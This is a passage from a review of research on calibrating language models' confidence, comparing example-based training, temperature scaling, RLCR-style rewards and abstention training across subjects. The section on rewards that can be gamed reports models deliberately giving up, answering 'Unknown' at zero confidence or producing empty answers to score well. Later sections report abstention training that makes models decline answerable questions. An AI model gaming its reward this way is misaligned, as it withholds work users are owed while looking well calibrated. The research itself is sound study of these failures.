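Agreement alone is a poor target, because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times in a row. The researchers therefore collected all the questions in a dataset with the same agreement score and checked how often the most common answer was right. On academic questions, for instance, eight matching answers out of ten might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%. The target confidence for a question was

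ĉ = a(s) + ε

where s is the agreement score, a(s) is the accuracy observed at that score, and ε is a random number between −0.05 and 0.05. The noise was there to discourage the model from memorizing a handful of fixed values. Each training example then consisted of the question, the model's own most common answer and this confidence figure. After training, the model could give a confidence in one attempt, without answering ten times.

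The example answer was the model's most common one, even when it was wrong, so the training taught the model no new facts. Its accuracy rose by only 0.01, which is within the margin of error. Any rise in the model's AUC therefore can't be due to greater knowledge of the subject, whereas the art students discriminated better because they had learned about art.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained the model on raw agreement, without converting it to accuracy. The model's discrimination was just as good, but its ECE on the trained subjects was 0.27 higher. So agreement among answers taught the model to tell better answers from worse ones, and the conversion set its overall level of confidence.

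That conversion may not transfer well to a new subject. Before any training, agreement was a good estimate of accuracy on trivia, where using it directly as confidence gave an ECE of 0.08. The same procedure gave 0.29 on academic questions and 0.27 on arithmetic. Eight matching answers out of ten therefore indicate different levels of accuracy in different subjects, and a model can't infer in advance what level they indicate in law.

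### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

The researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini on 2,000 academic questions (MMLU-PRO), 2,000 arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and 800 trivia questions (TriviaQA). They then tested it on new questions from those sets and on questions about medicine (MetaMedQA), law (LegalBench) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA, where each question has one true answer and one popular false one).

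On the trained subjects, ECE fell by 0.57 on average and AUC rose by 0.17. On the new subjects, ECE fell by 0.03 and AUC rose by 0.05. The table has the results for a model trained on all three sets together.

| Test questions | Accuracy before training | ECE, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic (trained) | 0.30 | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 |
| Arithmetic (trained) | 0.21 | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 |
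| Trivia (trained) | 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 |
| Misconceptions (new) | 0.81 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.69 | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| Law (new) | 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |

The two changes in ECE aren't directly comparable, because the untrained model started out much worse calibrated on the trained subjects. Even perfect calibration would have lowered its ECE on the new subjects by only about 0.22, so the ratio of the two changes, about a twentieth, is not a good measure of how much of the calibration gain carried over.

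The difference in starting points probably comes from how the researchers chose the questions. In the three training sets, the model very often gave the same answer to a question all ten times. To get a more even spread of agreement scores, the researchers dropped many of these questions from both the training and test sets. The remaining questions were harder, and the model got only 21% to 49% of them right. The researchers didn't filter the new subjects this way, and the model got 58% to 81% of those questions right.

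The untrained model seems to have been about equally confident on all six sets. It usually stated a confidence of 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95. If a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so ECE plus accuracy equals average confidence. In the table, that sum is between 0.91 and 0.96 for every set. The untrained model's ECE was therefore higher on harder questions and had little to do with the subject itself.

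A fairer comparison uses the values after training, when ECE was 0.04 to 0.08 on the trained subjects and 0.18 to 0.20 on the new ones. The model's stated confidence was clearly less reliable outside its training subjects, though in medicine and law it was more reliable than before training.

The AUC results are more encouraging. AUC rose on all three new subjects, including the one where calibration got worse. Some of that gain may come from the model using more confidence values. When nearly every answer gets one of three values, many right and wrong answers tie, and using more values breaks those ties. But the number of values doesn't seem to matter much beyond a certain point. The model trained on trivia used 81 different values with the random noise in its targets and only 12 without it, but average AUC on the trained subjects was practically the same.

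### Did the model just become less confident?

Good calibration can fail to transfer if a model has learned only how hard its training questions were on average, like the model described earlier that gives every answer 60% confidence. This could partly explain GPT-4.1-mini's results, since it trained on questions it mostly got wrong and may have learned to be less confident in general.

Several results from Steyvers and colleagues fit this explanation, though they don't propose it themselves. If training mainly lowered the model's confidence, it should have improved calibration most where the model was most overconfident and worsened it where it was already nearly right. Across the new subjects, calibration improved most in law, where accuracy was lowest, and improved less in medicine. It got worse on common misconceptions, where accuracy was highest. The order was the same for Llama-3.1-70B,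 the other model in the study, whose ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.08 in law and from 0.27 to 0.09 in medicine, and rose from 0.08 to 0.18 on misconceptions. But three subjects are very few, and they differ in more than difficulty.

When GPT-4.1-mini was trained only on arithmetic, its ECE on academic questions fell from 0.61 to 0.08, close to the 0.05 it reached when trained on academic questions. Both sets were hard for the model, so low confidence learned on one would suit the other. Arithmetic training also raised its AUC on academic questions to 0.62, compared with 0.68 after training on academic questions.

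The model trained only on trivia had practiced on easier questions, about half of which it got right. After training, its ECE on arithmetic was still 0.38. Its arithmetic accuracy had fallen from 21% to 6%, so the training also made it worse at arithmetic. It must have been overconfident, since confidence can't be 38 points below 6%. A model that had learned to recognize its own mistakes should have lowered its confidence much further.

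Lower confidence alone wouldn't raise AUC, so the model apparently learned both to lower its confidence overall and to judge somewhat better which answers to trust. The overall drop in confidence can look like impressive transfer when the new questions are as hard as the old ones, and like harm when they are easier.

The same thing can happen to professionals. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. The analysts judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger and said how sure they were. They also gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

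Before the course, the analysts were overconfident on the ranges, which they made far too narrow, and the course made them much better calibrated on this task. But they were already underconfident on the true-or-false statements, and were more so afterward. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly reduced analysts' confidence and did not make them better at monitoring their own judgment. They point out that they were lucky to have included both tasks, since the course would have looked highly effective on the ranges alone and harmful on the statements alone.

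The course materials may partly explain this. They discussed overconfidence much more than underconfidence, and taught analysts to imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why. GPT-4.1-mini received no such instruction, but its training was similarly one-sided, because nearly all of the examples called for less confidence than it would have stated without training. Including more easy questions in the training set might have improved the model's calibration on TruthfulQA, but Steyvers and colleagues didn't test this.

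### Rating one answer and comparing two

Besides changing the subject to medicine and law, Steyvers and colleagues tested a change of task. The model saw two questions and picked the one it was more likely to answer correctly, without having to produce a number. To train this, they paired questions that had different agreement scores and marked the one with the higher score as the right choice.

Two scores measure the model's comparisons. The first is how often the model picks the question with higher agreement, which rose by 0.12 on the trained subjects and by 0.07 on new ones. The second is how often, when the model gets one question in a pair right and the other wrong, it picks the one it gets right. This score rose by 0.05 on both trained and new subjects, so the skill of comparing carried over to new subjects fairly well.

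Neither skill carried over to the other, even though a model that can tell it deserves 80% confidence on one question and 40% on another would seem to have what it needs to choose between them. Models trained to compare questions were no better calibrated when they rated single answers, which is unsurprising because they had never practiced giving numbers. More surprisingly, their AUC didn't improve either (it changed by −0.02). Models trained to rate single answers became slightly worse at picking the question with higher agreement, also by 0.02.

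Steyvers and colleagues infer that the model learns rating and comparing as separate routines, rather than using a single sense of confidence for both. Alternatively, the model may have such a sense but have learned to use it only when a prompt looks like those in training. These results can't separate the two explanations, because each task always came with its own wording. Either way, a model that gives sensible confidence figures may still be bad at choosing which of two questions to pass on to a human expert.

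Similarly, the analysts' improvement on the ranges was unrelated to any improvement on the true-or-false statements, even though both tasks were about the populations of large cities. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also found that practice on some probability tasks didn't help at all with others.

Training on both tasks together worked better. The next table compares how well models rated answers on the new subjects when they had practiced only ratings and when they had practiced both tasks.

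| Model and subject | ECE, ratings only → both tasks | AUC, ratings only → both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, misconceptions | 0.18 → 0.13 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, medicine | 0.18 → 0.15 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, law | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.63 → 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, misconceptions | 0.18 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, medicine | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, law | 0.08 → 0.03 | 0.64 → 0.71 |

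The second task helped both models in medicine and law. On misconceptions it helped only GPT-4.1-mini, whose ECE of 0.13 was still slightly worse than the 0.10 it had before any training. Also training on ratings made GPT-4.1-mini better at comparing questions on new subjects (its agreement score rose from 0.67 to 0.73) but made Llama-3.1-70B worse (from 0.69 to 0.66), so training on one kind of confidence judgment can interfere with another. Joint training presumably also involved more examples, which could account for some of the benefit.

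Variety of subjects seems to matter too. When GPT-4.1-mini was trained to compare questions from one of the three training sets and tested on another, its agreement score changed by between −0.03 and +0.02, which is hardly any transfer. After training on all three sets, it improved on each of the new subjects, by 0.03 to 0.09. This matches the finding that varied examples help people apply what they have learned elsewhere, although here, too, the model trained on more sets had also seen more examples.

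These experiments date from 2025, and both models are well behind the best models of late 2026. The exact figures may not hold for newer models, which answer more questions correctly and may start from a different level of confidence.

### Corrections that move between subjects

A developer can also adjust a model's confidence without teaching it to state a number. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides all the scores by the same number τ first:

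pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here zᵢ is the score of option i, and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose two options have scores of 2 and 0. With τ = 1, the model gives the first option a probability of 88%, and with τ = 2 it gives 73%. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. A developer picks the τ that best fits a set of questions with known answers.

This changes little besides the model's level of confidence, so it is a good test of whether such changes transfer to other domains. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on multiple-choice questions with four small models that had become badly calibrated through training on human preferences. The paper compared it with a new method, CALM, which changes the model's weights. CALM trains the model on correct answers while adjusting a set of temperature-like numbers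 so that the model spreads its probabilities more evenly on held-out questions. This nested arrangement is called bilevel optimization. The table gives the ECE of the models' answer probabilities.

| Model | No correction | Temperature fitted on the same kind of questions | Temperature fitted on other material | CALM trained on other material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
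| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

A temperature fitted on the same kind of questions worked very well. One fitted on other material made two of the four models worse and barely helped a third. CALM improved all four models, but Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. The results for Mistral-7B and the Llama model also varied a lot between training runs.

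In a second test, Jin and colleagues kept the answer format the same and changed only the questions. They trained the models on one set of open-ended factual questions, tested them on another, and measured confidence by the agreement among sampled answers. CALM reduced the average calibration error from 0.085 to 0.067, though the error barely changed for two of the models. The other training methods they tried increased the average error.

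CALM's gains are evidence that calibration can transfer across domains, but they are weak evidence that a model has become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The method improves calibration by pushing overconfident models away from extreme probabilities, and Jin and colleagues mainly report calibration error and accuracy, neither of which measures that ability. The AUC results from GPT-4.1-mini are more informative on this point, even though its calibration improved less.

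Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, corrected the wording of answers without changing the model's weights. Their system first estimates how confident the model should be, for example from agreement among 20 sampled answers. It then adjusts the estimate with a simple curve fitted on questions with known answers, looks up phrases such as "probably" that readers would associate with the adjusted figure, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. The researchers used three other language models in place of human readers to judge how confident the rewritten answers sounded.

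They fitted the curve separately on each of three datasets and applied each fit to all three. MMLU consists of academic exam questions, SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and TruthfulQA is the set of questions about misconceptions. The table shows the average reduction in calibration error across five models when the estimate came from sampled answers.

| Curve fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
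|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

Every combination improved, which looks much better than the results for temperature scaling. Oddly, the curve from TruthfulQA worked better on MMLU than MMLU's own curve did. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to how overconfident the models were on each dataset. By the sampling measure, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 18 percentage points on MMLU and by 33 on each of the other datasets. They argue that a dataset with mild overconfidence provides little information for fitting a curve, so a stronger correction from another dataset can work better. In general, though, a borrowed curve came closest to matching a dataset's own curve when the two datasets had similar amounts of overconfidence.

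As long as the curve slopes upward, it can't improve discrimination by itself, because it moves answers up or down the confidence scale without changing their order. The rewritten answers did discriminate better when the system used sampled answers. On MMLU, AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.64 with a curve fitted on the same dataset. AUC hardly changed when the system instead started from how confident the original wording sounded. The improvement therefore came from the sampled answers, which gave better information about which answers were right.

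The models were also overconfident on all three datasets, so a correction that lowered confidence on one was likely to help on the others. If they had been underconfident on one, as the analysts were on their true-or-false statements, the same correction would probably have worsened their calibration there.

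## Rewarding a model for accurate confidence

The models in the previous section learned to state their confidence by copying examples. Developers can also teach this with reinforcement learning, which they already use to improve models at mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers. In those subjects, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

That reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so training on it does nothing to make that confidence accurate. It also encourages guessing, because a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" gets 0.

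In one example from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked two models to name the 2018 winner of the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize. The model trained with the usual reward gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The model trained with a reward that also depends on confidence gave a different wrong name, but with only 25% confidence, and wrote that this person was not well known in the field.

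### A reward that makes honesty pay

Their method is called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question, answers it, discusses what might be wrong with the answer, and states a confidence. The reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The first term is the usual reward. The second is a penalty, known as the Brier score, for the gap between confidence and result. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q².

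If an answer has a chance p of being right, its average reward is

E[R] = p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The table shows the average reward for two answers.

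| Chance of being right | States 30% | States 80% | States 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.16 | −0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

A model that can choose between these answers earns the most by giving the second one and stating 80% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, which is never better than an honest attempt.

This derivation identifies the best behavior only for the training questions. It also assumes that the model can estimate p. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would score best by stating its average accuracy as its confidence every time. Only experiments can show whether RLCR teaches something more useful.

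### RLCR outside its training subjects

Damani and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the other on 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so that the model often lacked information.

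They tested the HotpotQA version on six other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. They tested the mathematics version on five datasets from other subjects. Each cell below gives the results for the untrained model, ordinary reinforcement learning and RLCR, in that order.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7 / 63.0 / 62.1 | 0.53 / 0.37 / 0.03 | 0.54 / 0.50 / 0.69 |
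| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.3 / 53.9 / 56.2 | 0.40 / 0.46 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.50 / 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1 / 72.9 / 72.7 | 0.39 / 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.56 / 0.47 / 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 47.8 / 52.5 / 50.9 | 0.45 / 0.49 / 0.25 | 0.53 / 0.52 / 0.60 |

On new subjects, ordinary reinforcement learning left the model worse calibrated than it was before training, while RLCR cut calibration error roughly in half. After HotpotQA training, AUC was nearly as high on the new datasets as on HotpotQA, which is good evidence that the model's ability to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones transferred. The model trained on mathematics gained less.

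Calibration error varied a lot between datasets. The HotpotQA version had an error of 0.06 on a trivia set where it got 61% right, about the same accuracy as on HotpotQA. Its error was 0.34 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions where it got 12% right, and 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right. If the model was consistently overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% on the first and 61% on the second. Its confidence would then be only 15 percentage points higher on CommonsenseQA, though its accuracy was 79 points higher.

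CommonsenseQA also shows how misleading calibration error can be. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a calibration error of only 0.09, much better than RLCR, because the model was nearly certain of everything and the test happened to be easy. Its AUC was 0.50, which is chance level, compared with 0.73 for RLCR.

RLCR's improvement might come from its instructions to discuss possible errors rather than from its reward. The researchers tested this by giving the same instructions to the model trained with the ordinary reward. Its calibration error on new subjects fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. When they told the RLCR model to skip the discussion, its error rose from 0.21 to 0.26, so the reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. They didn't report AUC for these variants, so we don't know how much the discussion helps a model give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong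 ones.

They also trained a separate model to judge the ordinary model's answers. Its AUC was 0.66 on HotpotQA, nearly as good as RLCR's, but only 0.58 on the other datasets. They suggest that RLCR may do better because a model judging its own answer can use what it computed while answering the question.

### A second method, and a rerun of both

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward by a different method. Some users want an answer even if it is probably wrong, and others want one only if it is almost certainly right. They worked out a reward for each level of caution and averaged over all levels. If every level is equally likely, the average is 2qz − q², which is the RLCR reward written another way.

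They trained Qwen3-4B, an even smaller model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, ordinary reinforcement learning gave a calibration error of 0.30 (on a smoothed version of ECE), an AUC of 0.89 and 61% accuracy. The new reward gave a calibration error of 0.08, an AUC of 0.95 and 62% accuracy. On a harder set of problems, it lowered the error from 0.56 to 0.18, raised AUC from 0.79 to 0.90 and slightly improved accuracy.

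Wu and colleagues tested transfer by giving the model SimpleQA without further training. Compared with the untrained model, calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46 and AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, while accuracy stayed at about 6%. They conclude that calibration is a transferable skill, separate from factual knowledge. The rise in AUC partly supports this conclusion. But an error of 0.46 at 6% accuracy means the model was still about 50% confident, on average, in answers that were nearly always wrong. They also didn't report how confident the model was on SimpleQA after ordinary reinforcement learning.

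Lee and Lee (2026) make that kind of comparison in *RL-ARC*. They trained models on mathematics with the ordinary reward, with RLCR, and with a version of behavioral calibration that combines confidence figures from individual reasoning steps. They also tested their own method, RL-ARC, in which the model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward is lower if the answer is wrong and the model was highly confident in its reasoning, or if the answer is right and the two confidence figures differ.

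All three confidence rewards improved calibration on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE was 0.40 with the ordinary reward and between 0.18 and 0.23 with the confidence rewards. For Qwen3-8B, ECE was 0.32 with the ordinary reward and between 0.15 and 0.17 with the confidence rewards. The next table shows the averages for six datasets outside mathematics, three on reasoning and three on factual knowledge.

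| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | ECE | AUC | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 51.4% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary reward | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Behavioral calibration | 47.0% | 0.22 | 0.51 | 51.4% | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

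Each confidence reward cut Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error by more than half but left its AUC about the same as before training, barely above chance. The model became less confident on new subjects, but its confidence didn't get noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

For Qwen3-8B, the untrained model had an AUC of 0.65, and training with the ordinary reward lowered it to 0.55. RLCR's advantage over the ordinary reward came mainly from avoiding this drop. Only RL-ARC clearly exceeded the untrained model, by 0.04.

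Lee and Lee also trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with the RLCR reward, much as Damani and colleagues had. On mathematics and factual questions, the model's AUC was 0.57, well below the 0.68 in the original experiment. The test sets differed, which may explain part of the gap. Calibration on new subjects improved in all of these experiments, but whether discrimination improved depended on the model, the training data and the test.

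### Rewards that a model can game

A seemingly small change to the RLCR reward can make deliberately wrong answers score better than honest ones. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines doubling the penalty, so that R = z − 2(q − z)². An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right then scores −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence still scores 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever the model's chance of being right is below 50%. With a logarithmic penalty, the cutoff is about 65%.

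The researchers used these rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions with some of the paragraphs removed. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly after this training.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Double penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

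The relative losses were largest on hard questions, as expected if the model gave up where it was least likely to succeed. Sometimes it answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On one set of mathematics problems, both flawed rewards drove accuracy to almost zero. On another, the double penalty lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a model doesn't always learn to exploit the flaw.

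Rewarding calibration alone works even worse. When Damani and colleagues tried it, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell to zero on both HotpotQA and the new datasets, but its ECE was also 0, a perfect score, so someone who looked only at calibration would conclude that the training had transferred flawlessly.

Tan and colleagues prove that the RLCR reward is safe from this kind of gaming, but it only weakly rewards improvement on difficult questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the ordinary reward but only 0.0075 to the RLCR reward. This could be one reason RLCR made Lee and Lee's models slightly less accurate on mathematics than ordinary training did, though nobody has tested that explanation.

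### Confidence levels that a model never tries

Even a well-designed reward can only act on what a model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three small models to answer each mathematics problem ten times and state their confidence. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and they stated high confidence in wrong answers too. If a model never says it is "20% sure", training can't reinforce that response, even when it would have received a higher reward.

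They show that the pressure on a model to state a particular confidence more often is

πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

where πᵢ is how often it currently states that confidence, uᵢ is the average reward for doing so, and J is its average reward over all the figures it states. Suppose its answers to a certain kind of question have a 30% chance of being right, and it says "90%" in 99 cases out of 100 and "30%" in the remaining one. Under the RLCR reward, "90%" earns −0.27 on average and "30%" earns 0.09, so J is about −0.27 and the pressure toward "30%" is about 0.0036. If the model used both figures equally often, the pressure would be 0.09, or 25 times as strong.

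The effects persist after training. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics tests, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The same cause may explain why the confidence of Damani and colleagues' model differed so little between SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning. For each question, they collect 50 of the model's answers. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the share of the 50 that were correct and that answer's own score (1 if correct, 0 if not). They then pick the same number of examples at each confidence level, so that the model gets used to stating low confidence as well as high. The model learns to state its confidence from both correct and incorrect answers, but it learns reasoning only from correct ones.

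### Does reward transfer better than examples?

Many researchers expect reinforcement learning to transfer better than training on examples, and Wang and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both give this as a reason for using it. The usual source is a 2025 paper by Chu and others. According to the 2026 survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Chu's team found that the longer they trained models on examples, the worse the models did on unfamiliar versions of a card game and a navigation task. The team concluded that models memorize when trained on examples but generalize when trained with rewards.

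Later work suggests that the examples were partly responsible. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that models trained on examples could follow altered instructions at first but quickly lost this ability. It attributes the loss to the training prompts, which all had the same wording, so the models learned to respond to that wording.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to unequal amounts of data as a reason reinforcement learning can generalize better than training on examples. In reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at each problem, eight in their experiments, whereas training on examples often uses a single correct solution. Qwen2.5-7B did worse on tests outside mathematics when trained on one solution per problem than after reinforcement learning. When the researchers matched the total number of attempts,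 about 138,000, the two methods did equally well. Training on examples from a mixture of sources did better than reinforcement learning. However, 90% of the best mixture came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so the model trained on it indirectly gained some of the benefits of reinforcement learning.

The results so far all measure how often models answer correctly, which may not tell us much about confidence. Wang and colleagues compare confidence more directly, using Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics. Each cell below gives the average for eight mathematics datasets, then the average for eight datasets from other subjects.

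| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 / 45.4 | 0.34 / 0.47 | 0.72 / 0.66 |
| Ordinary reward | 64.2 / 43.9 | 0.32 / 0.52 | 0.73 / 0.64 |
| Examples only (CalibSFT) | 58.5 / 46.4 | 0.14 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 65.3 / 44.0 | 0.14 / 0.31 | 0.82 / 0.69 |
| Examples, then RLCR | 67.2 / 45.7 | 0.09 / 0.18 | 0.86 / 0.71 |

Training on examples and training with reward improved the accuracy of the model's confidence about equally on mathematics. On other subjects, training on examples gave the better calibration but left the model worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones (discrimination) than it was before training. RLCR, the reward method, improved discrimination slightly, by 0.04. If discrimination is what matters, these results fit the common view that reward transfers better.

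However, one comparison is weak evidence. CalibSFT's examples all came from mathematics and were meant to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Steyvers and colleagues trained on examples from three subjects, which improved discrimination on new subjects about as much as RLCR did here, so variety in the training data may matter as much as the choice of method.

The combination did best on confidence in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but adding examples can lower accuracy. Damani and colleagues gave a model 500 examples of how to discuss its uncertainty before training it on mathematics with RLCR. On other subjects, this model had a higher AUC than one trained with RLCR alone (0.66 vs. 0.60) but lower accuracy (43.8% vs. 50.9%). It often worked out the right answer and then entered an unrelated number, as if every question were a mathematics problem. A one-sentence warning in the prompt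 raised accuracy to 49.8% but lowered AUC to 0.62, erasing most of the AUC gain over RLCR alone.

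## Training a model not to guess

A model that states its confidence leaves it to the user to decide which answers to trust. A model that has learned to abstain makes this decision itself, so its developers must choose how sure it has to be before it answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give a simple rule for this. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the required level of confidence. An answer with a chance p of being right then earns, on average,

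p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2, so the model should give the first answer and withhold the second. The usual reward for correct answers, which always favors guessing, is the case where t = 0.

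Like the RLCR reward, the rule helps only if the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be right.

### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 expert-level questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering. A wrong answer lowers the main score by as much as a right one raises it, which is the rule above with t = 0.5. When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 on a scale from −100 to 100. A year later the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 54.

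Artificial Analysis also reports how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. In October and November 2026, the share was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a main score of 48. Together, the two measures imply that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Which model did better depends on the cost of an error:

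| Cost of a wrong answer | Required confidence (t) | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59 | 65 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 54 | 48 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 45 | 13 |

The last row is only illustrative, since either model might decline more often if its instructions mentioned the higher cost.

A low guessing rate can also come from declining too much. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in an earlier version of the ranking, at 1%. The rate doesn't measure how many of the declined questions a model would have answered correctly.

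### Replacing wrong answers with "I don't know"

The best-known way to teach abstention is refusal-aware tuning, or R-tuning, which Zhang and others introduced in 2023. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers ask the model questions with known answers and note which ones it gets wrong. They then fine-tune the model on the same questions, with "I don't know" as the target for those it got wrong and the correct answer as the target for the rest.

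This method's weakness is that the model may learn which questions look unanswerable instead of which ones it can't answer. Suppose it gets most questions about minor politicians wrong. It can fit the training data by declining whenever a question contains an unfamiliar name and a date. It would then decline a question about an obscure-sounding mayor even if it could answer correctly, and guess at the number of pages in the first edition of a famous novel because nothing about that question looks difficult.

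Tests of abstention often include many questions that nobody could answer. For example, "A car drives for three hours. How far does it go?" omits the speed, which a careful reader can see without knowing anything about cars. A model could become very good at spotting such questions and still invent an answer when it has forgotten a fact, which would be hard to notice from these tests.

### When the prompt stops mentioning "I don't know"

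In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used rewards to teach a model to abstain. On short questions, a correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0.1 and a wrong answer earned 0, so answering earned more on average than abstaining if the answer had more than a 10% chance of being right. The training questions included trivia and mathematics problems, a quarter of which were unanswerable.

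Even this small reward made Qwen3-4B much more cautious. It recognized 74% of unanswerable mathematics problems, up from 6%. On SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions, its share of wrong answers fell from 71% to 13%, but its share of correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. The researchers plot one training run, for the other model they trained. In that run, wrong answers to trivia questions dropped sharply within about 40 steps, and correct answers became much more common only afterward.

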